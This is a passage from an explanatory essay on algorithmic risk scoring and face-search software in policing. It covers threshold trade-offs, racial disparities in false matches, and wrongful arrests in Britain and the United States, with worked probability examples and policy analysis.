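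Such faults can do harm even when a system has the right objective. In the Netherlands, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026) found that swapped formulas in a tool called OxRec led to wrong estimates of reoffending risk in about a quarter of recommendations. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid says the probation service has paused OxRec until it is fixed, which requires correcting the formulas but not changing the objective.

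*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that Spain's interior ministry is preparing new risk factors for VioGén after studying dozens of killings and attempted killings. The next government will decide whether to introduce them. A factor that appears in most of those cases will be useful only if it is less common among the many thousands of women who reported violence and were not attacked again. Even then, the ministry will have to check whether police protection kept those women safe or they would have been safe without it.

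## The UK police face search: who sets the match threshold

VioGén uses thresholds to sort women by the danger they face, while British police use one to decide when two photographs look similar enough that the person in one of them might be a suspect.

The Police National Database holds about 19 million *custody images*, the photographs officers take of people they have arrested. When a security camera or doorbell records an unknown suspect, an officer can submit that picture, the *probe image*, and search the custody images for the same face. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test of the software. The Home Office is the ministry in charge of policing in England and Wales.

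A face search is meant to identify the person in a picture. As a proxy, the software scores how similar two pictures are. A suspect's brother can score high, and the suspect can score low if the picture is blurred.

### From a face to a score

Face search software converts each photograph into a *vector*, a list of often several hundred numbers. Developers train a neural network to do this, using many pictures of each person, until pictures of the same person give similar vectors and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones. The software stores the vectors for the custody images in advance, so a search only has to compare the new photograph's vector with the stored ones.

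A common way to compare vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

Suppose each vector had only three numbers. The probe is (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two custody images are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so the score is the sum of the products of matching entries. The first custody image scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the second scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. With a threshold of 0.9, the software returns only the first as a *candidate*.

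The national database uses software from a German company, Cognitec, which may calculate its scores differently. Scores from different products are not comparable, and a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that two pictures show the same person.

Without a threshold, the software always returns somebody, even when the person in the probe image has never been arrested. Setting a threshold allows it to return an empty list. A trained operator looks through any candidates and passes a likely match to the investigating officer.

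### What a higher threshold costs

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software for the Home Office. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and police cadets. It mixed them with about 180,000 real custody images from London's Metropolitan Police, drawn equally from six groups: Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose picture was in the database and 3,914 for those whose picture was not.

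When the person was in the database, the software ranked the correct image first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The difficulty is knowing whether the top candidate is a close enough match, because when the person is not in the database, the top candidate is always someone else.

The table applies the laboratory's error rates to 10,000 searches, assuming that half of the people in the probe images are in the database. The real share is unknown because police run these searches on people they have not identified.

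| Threshold | Suspects found | Suspects missed | Searches for absent people that return a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4,990 | 10 | 1,630 |
| 0.75 | 4,975 | 25 | 655 |
| 0.80 | 4,950 | 50 | 135 |
| 0.85 | 4,870 | 130 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 4,595 | 405 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 misses 80 more suspects and avoids 125 false results. Raising it to 0.90 misses another 275 suspects and avoids the last 10 false results. Choosing 0.80 over 0.85 therefore means accepting about one and a half extra false results for each extra suspect found. If only a tenth of the suspects were in the database, it would mean accepting about 14.

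A detective might think either level of false results is well worth accepting, since most of them take up only a few minutes of an operator's time, but someone arrested because of one would probably disagree.

### Whose faces the software confuses

The false results were very unevenly distributed. The next table converts the laboratory's rates into false results per 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database. The last column gives the share of people the software found at a threshold of 0.90 when they were in the database.

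| Person in the probe image | False results at 0.80 | At 0.85 | At 0.90 | Found at 0.90 if present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 0 | 0 | 91.3% |
| Asian | 400 | 20 | 0 | 97.9% |
| Black | 550 | 60 | 0 | 86.9% |
| Black women | 990 | 120 | 0 | 90.1% |
| Black men | 40 | 0 | 0 | 83.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rates are 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people and 9.9% for Black women. The white figure is uncertain because it equals its own standard error, as it would if a single white volunteer had produced all the false results. The true ratio between the groups could therefore be well above or below 100, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

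Raising the threshold increased the ratio between the false result rates for Black and white people but reduced the difference in percentage points. At 0.70, 51% of probes of Black people returned a false result, compared with 12% of probes of white people, a ratio of about four to one. At 0.80, the ratio was more than a hundred to one, but the difference had fallen from 39 percentage points to 5.5. At 0.85, there were too few false results to establish any difference. Headlines reported the hundredfold figure, but the number of false results matters more to people in the database.

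The software returned no false results in 3,914 searches at the 0.90 threshold, but the true rate could still be about 8 in 10,000, and perhaps higher, because the same volunteers appear in several photographs. There was also a racial gap at this threshold, with the software missing 17% of Black men who were in the database, compared with 2% of Asian people. When the software misses a suspect, the victim's case may go unsolved.

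A false result harms the stranger whose custody image comes back, not the person in the probe image. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. To estimate who those strangers would be in practice, the laboratory reweighted its searches to match police arrest figures, using a threshold of 0.70. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the top false candidates. Black people overall made up about 10% of the arrests and 25% of the top false candidates.

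When each group had the same number of probes, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates. The laboratory concluded that whom police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. Even with unbiased software, most of the people wrongly returned would be Black if police searched mostly for Black suspects.

### A database a hundred times larger

The real database has about 106 times as many images as the laboratory's, so each search has many more chances to find a lookalike. If every image carried the same small, independent chance of a false match, a false positive rate *f* in the test would grow to:

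$$1 - (1 - f)^{106}$$

At a threshold of 0.80, the overall rate would rise from 2.7% to about 94%, and at 0.85 it would rise from 0.2% to about 19%. At 0.90 the formula gives zero, but the test could not rule out a true rate of 8 in 10,000, which would become roughly 8%.

These figures are probably too high. False matches are not independent, since some faces resemble many others and most resemble few. White men, who produced the fewest false matches in the test, also account for most arrests. But this does not lower the risk for every group. If Black women's share of the database matched their 1% share of arrests, the database would still hold about 190,000 images of them, over six times as many as the laboratory used.

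Image quality would also change the results. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. A still from a shop camera may be much worse, and the laboratory notes that police may need a different threshold for different kinds of picture. The laboratory's rates are good evidence that the software treats groups unequally, but they don't reliably predict how many strangers the national search returns.

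### The threshold goes up and comes down again

Police chiefs learned in September 2024, more than a year before the public did, that a review by the laboratory had found more false matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under, according to internal documents described in Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces across the UK, ordered forces to raise the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias.

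The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the next month.

Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters what threshold the police now use. The Home Office did say that, at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if their image is in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and 99.5% at 0.75. If the ministry took its figure from the same test, the operational threshold was probably 0.80 or lower.

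The fall from 56% to 14% is a poor measure of what detectives lost, because a search counts as productive whether the candidate is the burglar or a stranger. A threshold of zero would raise the figure to 100% without making the search any better at solving crimes. The police needed to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

The laboratory's results suggest that many were not. In its test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches, far less than three-quarters. But blurred pictures lower the scores of correct matches, so the higher threshold must have removed more of them in real searches. The council could have settled the question by sampling a few hundred searches that had candidates only under the lower threshold and checking how many led to the right person.

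The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates how organisations use personal data, could not object to the reversal because nobody had told it about the bias. In the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this disappointing, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives among women than men.

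People in the database had no say either, although false matches harm them. Many have no conviction. Wilding and Milmo report in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that the images include many people whom the police arrested but never charged.

### The police case for the lower threshold

According to the council's documents, the higher threshold reduced bias by race, age and sex but "had a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces complained that a once-effective tactic now gave "results of limited benefit". They had reason to value the search, because Home Office tests found that it returned seven times as many correct matches after a 2021 update to the algorithm.

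The case rests mainly on the checks that follow a search. According to the Home Office, police treat every result as intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer reviews any match, and investigators must look for other evidence before they act. The algorithm makes no decisions. The Home Office says these checks were in place before the laboratory's test and reduce the risk that police investigate the wrong person. After the test results, police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the search.

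The difference between the two kinds of error also favours the police argument. An operator can reject a wrong candidate, but nobody can review a correct match that the software never returned. A missed match may leave a rapist free to attack someone else. The search can also help identify missing people and the dead. As of November 2025, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database.

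Operators and detectives are supposed to reject wrong candidates, which is difficult because the software has picked out, from 19 million images, the strangers who look most like the suspect. If they caught nearly every wrong candidate, a low threshold would do little more than take up their time, and the forces would have been right to ask for it. The absence of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that they do, because forces would have to recognise their own mistakes and report them. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said the lack of known harm was "more by luck than design". Nobody knows how many people officers questioned because of a false match.

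### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

In the winter of 2025–26, police handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his parents' home in Southampton. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that a face search had matched him to footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. He offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton that day. Officers held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am.

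Choudhury, who has a beard, said the man in the footage looked about 18, with no facial hair, lighter skin and a bigger nose, and that only their curly hair was similar. By his account, the officers who came to interview him said they could tell from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". A spokesperson denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it was based on the investigating officers' own visual assessment after the match. Both statements could be true, because the software put Choudhury's picture in front of the officers and they agreed that it matched. But the second statement undermines the police case for a low threshold, because the visual assessment was supposed to catch false matches.

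Without Choudhury's match score, we can't tell whether the higher threshold would have prevented his arrest. Officers could have avoided it by checking his alibi first. A different rule on keeping photographs could also have prevented it. His image was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out, and released him without charge. They now have a second picture of him, and he fears it will lead to more arrests.

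Choudhury complained to the force and is claiming damages. An officer replied that the force did not need to raise his case as one to learn from, because the use of face searches was already under review at a strategic level. If other forces handle complaints the same way, the council has little chance of hearing about mistakes. South Wales Police had recently paid damages to a Black man they wrongly arrested after a face match and held for 13 hours, and American police have made similar arrests.

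### What the inspectors found

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services, which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its findings in November 2026. Police had run 291,341 retrospective face searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and 74% of them (about 216,000) returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. That share is higher than the 56% before the 2024 increase, but the two figures may not cover the same databases. Neither figure shows how many of the matches were correct.

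The inspectors found gaps in the checks that the police had relied on to justify the lower threshold. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence". (RFR is retrospective facial recognition, the search of recorded images.) Some investigators did not make enough enquiries before acting on a match. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they acted inappropriately.

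Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces. Forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, so more people could turn up as false candidates. Police also did not always log their searches, so a person could become a suspect without any record of why.

These findings point to misuse as well as a fault in the algorithm. They don't measure how common the misuse was, and a "small number of cases" could be a tiny share of 216,000. But the misuse was easy to foresee. Officers who don't know that a match is only a lead will act on it too readily at any threshold, and a lower threshold gives them more false matches.

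Kathryn Stone, the inspector responsible, said forces had to show that human judgement still governed decisions. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the chiefs' council, said police remained committed to using it ethically and proportionately, and welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Pete Fussey, a criminologist who has advised the police on facial recognition, noted that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but that the inspectors had found investigators accepting the computer's suggestions without question.

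In 2025 the inspectorate told forces to "fully exploit" the tool and to search any available image of a suspect before closing an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This makes sense for victims whose cases would otherwise go unsolved, but it also means more searches for people who are not in the database, and therefore more results showing someone other than the suspect.

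### Live cameras in London

Police also use *live facial recognition*, which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The technology is similar to the national face search, but the Metropolitan Police reports far fewer errors with it.

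By the Metropolitan Police's count, 2,067 of its 2,077 facial recognition alerts between September 2024 and September 2025 were correct. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* attributes 962 arrests in that period to the cameras. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that none of the arrests followed a false alert, and that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely identified. Eight of the ten were Black. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but Black people make up far less than 80% of London's population.

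One reason for the difference is that a watchlist is much shorter than a database of 19 million images, so a passer-by is less likely to resemble somebody on it. Officers can also check an alert within minutes by talking to the person in front of them, whereas Choudhury could not speak up until police were at his door.

The 99.5% figure is also easier to achieve than it looks, because it counts only alerts and leaves out anyone on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. A force could raise the figure by setting the threshold so high that the cameras rarely issued an alert. Judging the system fairly would require sending volunteers on a test watchlist past the cameras and counting how many it missed.

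A pilot in Croydon, in south London, used fixed cameras to scan almost half a million faces and produced one false alert. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that those figures came from a press release and that the Metropolitan Police had not released the full evaluation. The force also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year. That drop means little without a comparison with similar places that had no cameras, and the sheriff's figures in Pasco County have the same problem.

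### Ed Bridges and Shaun Thompson

The courts have dealt mostly with live cameras. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for Ed Bridges, who had challenged South Wales Police's use of them. It found that the force's rules left officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to put on watchlists, and that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased.

Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, brought the next major case. In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove who he was and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The campaign group that supported his case says the stop lasted over 20 minutes, although he had shown them several identity documents.

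Close relatives are hard for any face search to tell apart. The National Physical Laboratory's volunteers included a pair of identical twins, and the software never returned one in place of the other. But comparing the twins with each other produced scores as high as comparing two pictures of the same person. A threshold high enough to separate all close relatives would also reject many correct matches.

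Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the force's policy gave officers too much discretion. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026. According to its *Press Summary* (2026), the judges found that the policy set clear enough limits on where, why and against whom police could use the cameras, unlike the rules in the Bridges case.

As Page (2026) explains in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, Thompson's challenge was much narrower than that of Bridges, who had relied on equality and data protection law as well as human rights. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the police's equality duty. The court did not judge the technology's merits, so it did not have to decide how many false alerts are acceptable.

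After Thompson's case began, the Metropolitan Police narrowed its rules on who could go on a watchlist, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*. The group also says that the force paid Thompson a settlement for the stop and that he is seeking to appeal.

### A new algorithm and a new law

In December 2025, the Home Office promised to replace the Cognitec algorithm soon. It had bought a new one and expected to begin operational tests early in 2026. In November 2026, its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) said that forces could start to introduce the new algorithm "from next year", and described it as highly accurate and without bias.

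The ministry also announced plans for new laws. An independent watchdog would oversee police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, and could ask a court to stop a force that broke the rules. Police could use a technology only after independent tests for bias by age, sex and race. A legal code of practice would set standards for every force, and a specific law would require the use of facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) adds that the watchdog would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies. The inspectors had also called for clearer legislation, because no single law governs the technology and forces struggle to work out what they are allowed to do.

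An outside watchdog would fill a gap, since the police chiefs raised and lowered the threshold in 2024 without telling the data regulator why. But a test for bias will protect people only if it covers the threshold that officers use. The Home Office said earlier that police can use the new algorithm "at settings with no significant demographic variation". The old algorithm also had a setting, 0.85, at which false positives did not vary significantly between demographic groups. If the new one returns too few leads at its fair setting, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold as they did in 2024.

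## Wrongful arrests after face searches in the United States

More than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face searches have come to light in the United States in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026). Many American police forces, like British ones, have a rule that a match is only a lead and that officers must check it. Lawsuits over these arrests have revealed how officers checked the matches.

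### Robert Williams and the stolen watches

In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. A security contractor for the shop reviewed the video and sent a copy to the police. Five months later an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the video to search about 49 million photographs, including driving licence photos, for a similar face.

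Kashmir Hill reported in the New York Times in 2024 that the software returned 243 photographs ranked by similarity. An old licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was ninth. The examiner thought it was the best match and sent it to the Detroit police in a report, with a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest.

A detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up with five others and showed it to the contractor, who had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and a magistrate signed an arrest warrant. Williams's lawyers later alleged that the warrant application left out the still's poor quality and the fact that the contractor had never seen the thief in person.

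Officers handcuffed Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Police told him he was under arrest solely because of the face recognition line-up, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Williams held the still next to his face to show he was a different man. By his account, a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. Prosecutors dropped the case.

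Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or a line-up that directly follows one. Before they put a person identified by a face search in a line-up, they need other evidence connecting that person to the crime. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which a face search led to a warrant.

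The rule on line-ups matters most. A ban on arrests based on a face search alone would probably not have helped Williams, because the detective could also cite the contractor's identification of him in a line-up.

### Ten lookalikes in a million

Suppose a still is so blurred that one person in 100,000 matches it as well as the thief's own licence photograph does. A database of a million people will then contain about ten such lookalikes. If the thief is also in the database, there are about eleven close faces, and only one is the thief's. If the thief has never had a licence or been arrested, and so isn't in the database, all the close faces belong to innocent people. The software still ranks them unless the police have set a threshold high enough to exclude them.

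The police pick one of these faces and show it to a witness. In an ordinary line-up of six people, the police suspect someone for a reason other than resemblance, such as a fingerprint or a tip. An innocent suspect should then look no more like the culprit than the other five do, so a witness who guesses will pick the suspect about one time in six. After a face search, the suspect is in the line-up because they resemble the culprit, which usually isn't why the other five are there, so an honest witness with a good memory may well choose the lookalike.

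Bayes' theorem shows how little the witness has added:

$$\frac{P(\text{culprit} \mid E)}{P(\text{lookalike} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{culprit})}{P(\text{lookalike})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{culprit})}{P(E \mid \text{lookalike})}$$

*E* is the new evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the thief is in the database. A face picked from the close ones then has a 1 in 22 chance of being the thief's, or odds of 1 to 21. If the witness would pick the thief 80% of the time and a lookalike just as often, the last fraction is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 21. Even with both a search result and a witness, the chance that the person identified is the thief is still under 5%.

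Phone records would be much more informative. Suppose they would place the real thief near the shop 90% of the time, but a lookalike only 0.1% of the time. The last fraction is then 900, and records placing the suspect's phone near the shop would raise the chance of guilt from under 5% to about 98%. The records are useful because where a person was doesn't depend on the shape of their face. Bank records, work rosters and stolen goods are useful for the same reason.

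These numbers are invented, and they are more pessimistic than the numbers for a search with a good photograph would be. In the British laboratory's test, the software almost always ranked the right person first when that person was in the database. A witness can also add independent evidence, for example by recognising a neighbour or remembering a tattoo that the camera missed. Phone records are less useful as evidence when the lookalike lives near the shop.

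In a similar case in New York in 2025, a woman picked Trevis Williams from a photo line-up after a face search. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location put him about 12 miles from the scene. Police jailed him for more than two days, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

### How well people check a computer's suggestions

People often make mistakes when they check the results of a face search, although police forces assume that a careful officer will notice when the software has picked the wrong face. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), David White and colleagues tested people on the system that Australian officials used to look for passport fraud. Participants saw a photograph and a list of similar faces that the software had chosen from a large passport database, and had to say whether any of them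 was the same person. With adult faces, they were wrong more than half the time.

Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specialist examiners with long training did about 20 percentage points better. Experience alone did not seem to help, which is discouraging for police forces that rely on a detective or a shop's security contractor.

Being told that two faces match also influences people's judgment. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely two photographs were to show the same person. Some volunteers saw a label giving an earlier decision, supposedly made by a computer or another person. The labels moved their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever the supposed source.

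The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before, but the amount of similarity they needed before calling two faces the same had changed. An officer who receives a "match" may therefore look at the pictures carefully and still accept a resemblance that would otherwise have seemed too weak. The volunteers had nothing at stake, so the effect on police officers could be smaller or larger. A police force could reduce the effect by not telling reviewers which picture the software preferred, and by including some lists with no correct answer.

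### What the federal tests measure

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, runs the main public tests of face search software. In 2018, NIST reported that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a database of 26.6 million photographs, down from 4% in 2014. For leading algorithms, this failure rate has since fallen to around 0.1% with good mugshots.

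This figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, using pictures taken for identification. Williams was not the man in the video, and the still was poor. NACDL (2026), the American association of criminal defence lawyers, cites research by Aman Bhatta and colleagues, who found that blur and low resolution can greatly increase how often a search returns the wrong person.

In 2019, Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka published NIST's main study of demographic differences, which covered 189 algorithms and about 18 million photographs. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In database searches, Black women had the highest false positive rates, as in the British test. Some search algorithms showed no such gap, and these were among the most accurate.

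A police force that buys one of the best algorithms can therefore reduce the number of lookalikes and the racial gap. But better software cannot rule out lookalikes when the culprit is missing from the database, and it cannot help if officers search with the wrong picture, as they did in North Dakota.

### Angela Lipps and the fake ID

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to take tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. On 14 July, US Marshals in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps, 50, at gunpoint for the fraud while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she had never been to North Dakota.

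Police have confirmed that Lipps became a suspect after detectives in West Fargo, a separate city with its own face search software, ran the photograph on the fake ID and got her name. They passed it to Fargo's detectives, who wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance pictures of the woman in the bank. Fargo's police chief at the time, Dave Zibolski, explained in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that someone who uses a fake ID may not be the person in its photograph.

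If the fraudsters had copied a picture of Lipps from the internet onto the card, even software that never made a mistake would have identified her. Such software would have spared Robert Williams, but not necessarily Lipps, because it identifies the person in a photograph, and the police wanted to know who had robbed the banks.

West Fargo had the same lead but charged no one, saying it lacked the evidence. Fargo sent its case to the prosecutor. *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) includes a police timeline, according to which the prosecutor issued charges on 1 July and a judge signed the warrant. Lipps spent 108 days in jail in Tennessee and about eight more weeks in Fargo, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. She was free by Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records that put her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds.

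The face search was only one reason for the length of her detention. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), citing her own complaint, reports that Tennessee first had to resolve alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. FindLaw attributes the wait to her attempt to contest extradition. Fargo's police say they did not know she was in the local jail until 5 December, more than five weeks after she arrived.

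Lipps sued Fargo and its detective Lucas Heck for $10 million in September 2026. According to TechSpot, she alleges that Heck knew she lived in Tennessee and did not look like the woman in the video, and that he never told the judge that the search had used the fake ID. She also alleges that the city had no policy or training on face searches. ABC News notes that she does not accuse Heck of running the search himself.

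Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on 2 December that the city denies all her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case permanently. The city's police have given several accounts of what happened. They first said their detectives had used a state search tool, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. In March 2026 Zibolski admitted errors and apologised to the public, but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. He said he had found no malicious or intentional misconduct.

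In December 2025 the police and prosecutor concluded only that the new evidence left Lipps's involvement uncertain. One of her lawyers, Dane DeKrey, said they had asked for an admission that she was not involved "in any way" and had not received one (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

Zibolski also defended the arrest by pointing out that a prosecutor and a judge had each found probable cause, the level of evidence that US law requires for an arrest. "This is the criminal justice system at work," he said. But the prosecutor and the judge read the same file, so their reviews were not independent. If, as Lipps alleges, the file did not mention the fake ID, neither could have noticed the mistake.

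After the case became public, Fargo issued a temporary order on face searches. Prairie Public's *Fargo PD's use of facial recognition technology is now under review* (2026) lists its five requirements:

1. Only criminal investigators may use the technology.
2. A unit commander must approve each case first.
3. A state or federal body must run the search.
4. Detectives may not use another force's system.
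5. The commander must keep track of every submission.

These rules would have kept West Fargo's result out of the case, and a good commander might have asked what else connected Lipps with the frauds. But unlike Detroit's current rules, none of the five requires evidence apart from the face before an arrest. A state search with a blurred picture of the real fraudster could still produce a lookalike.

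### Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit

A federal judge in Kentucky has since ruled on whether police may arrest someone because of a face search alone. Police in Florence arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after he showed he was not at the bank at the time. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

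On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. He also found that Kilmer did not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which protects American officials from lawsuits unless they violated a clearly established right.

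Osorio has not won his case. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit at the outset considers whether the plaintiff's claims, if true, would be enough to support the case. Osorio still has to prove that Kilmer relied only on the match, and Kilmer denies doing anything wrong. Other courts may follow the decision, but a federal trial judge's ruling does not bind them.

Meredith also looked at what Kilmer had told the court that issued the warrant. He saw "good reason" to think the court would have refused the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. Such an explanation would help with a file like the one Lipps describes. According to Osorio's complaint, his local force already had a policy that a face search could not establish identity on its own, so a written policy had not been enough.

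The ruling leaves open what counts as corroboration. If a line-up is enough, police could still arrest someone in Williams's position, who looks like the culprit and is picked out by a witness for that reason. Detroit's settlement deals with that problem, but only in Detroit.

Techdirt's *Ohio Judge* describes a murder case in Ohio in which police saw a man named Tolbert on street cameras. They thought his build, hair, clothing and way of walking resembled those of the gunman in an earlier video. They obtained a clear picture of him from a shop and ran it through Clearview, a commercial face search program. A judge held that the result did not give them probable cause for a search warrant.

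The software may well have identified the man in the shop correctly, but the link between him and the gunman was weak because it rested on the officers' own impression. In a brief supporting the judge's decision to exclude the evidence, NACDL and the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the detective had deliberately or recklessly made false statements in the warrant application. Police who find the right suspect but get the warrant improperly can lose evidence they need to convict a murderer, so victims also have an interest in proper checks.

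### How many crimes solved, and how many wrongful arrests?

Police argue that face searches give them leads in cases that would otherwise stall, and that known mistakes are rare. New York's police reported that their specialist unit received 9,850 requests in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including matches in 68 murders and 66 rapes. A dozen or so known wrongful arrests across the country seem few compared with thousands of searches a year in one city.

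They also argue that individual officers are at fault. James White, Detroit's police chief at the time, blamed a wrongful arrest on investigative lapses instead of the software, according to Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023). The sheriff's office that runs Florida's face search system took the same position after Robert Dillon sued it. Police had arrested Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child in a town more than 300 miles from his home. He says the software rated him "a 93% match". The sheriff's office replied that results "are never 'matches'" and that only the arresting officer was liable, according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology* (2026).

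These officials have a point, since a phone call to an employer or a look at a bank statement could have prevented several of these arrests. But it is easy to foresee that busy detectives may skip such checks when a system gives them a ranked list of lookalikes. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares police AI with medical tests for infections, which are often designed to miss fewer cases even if they raise more false alarms. Doctors then examine the patients, which works because the examination can find things that the first test did not measure, but a line-up of faces mostly repeats the comparison that the search already made.

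The figures for solved crimes are hard to interpret. New York's 2,510 possible matches include an unknown number of wrong ones, and a correct match does not always lead to a conviction. Some of the suspects would have been caught anyway through fingerprints or a tip. A police department would need to compare similar cases with and without face searches to find out how many more crimes the searches help solve.

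The known number of wrongful arrests is probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. People usually enter the count only if they learn that a face search led to their arrest and then find a lawyer or a reporter. Police reports often don't mention the search, and some innocent defendants plead guilty to get out of jail sooner. A Washington Post investigation in January 2025 found 15 police departments, in 12 states, that had arrested people after a face search without independent evidence linking them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but the departments had little way of telling.

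If one in a hundred of New York's possible matches in 2019 had led to a wrongful arrest, there would have been 25 wrongful arrests in one city in one year, more than most public counts for the whole country. There is no evidence that the rate was that high, but the published figures are not enough to rule it out. A police force could measure the rate fairly cheaply by recording every search, following each lead to its outcome, and having an outside reviewer check a random sample of the arrests for evidence that did not depend on the suspect's face.

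## Which lessons carry over to more capable AI

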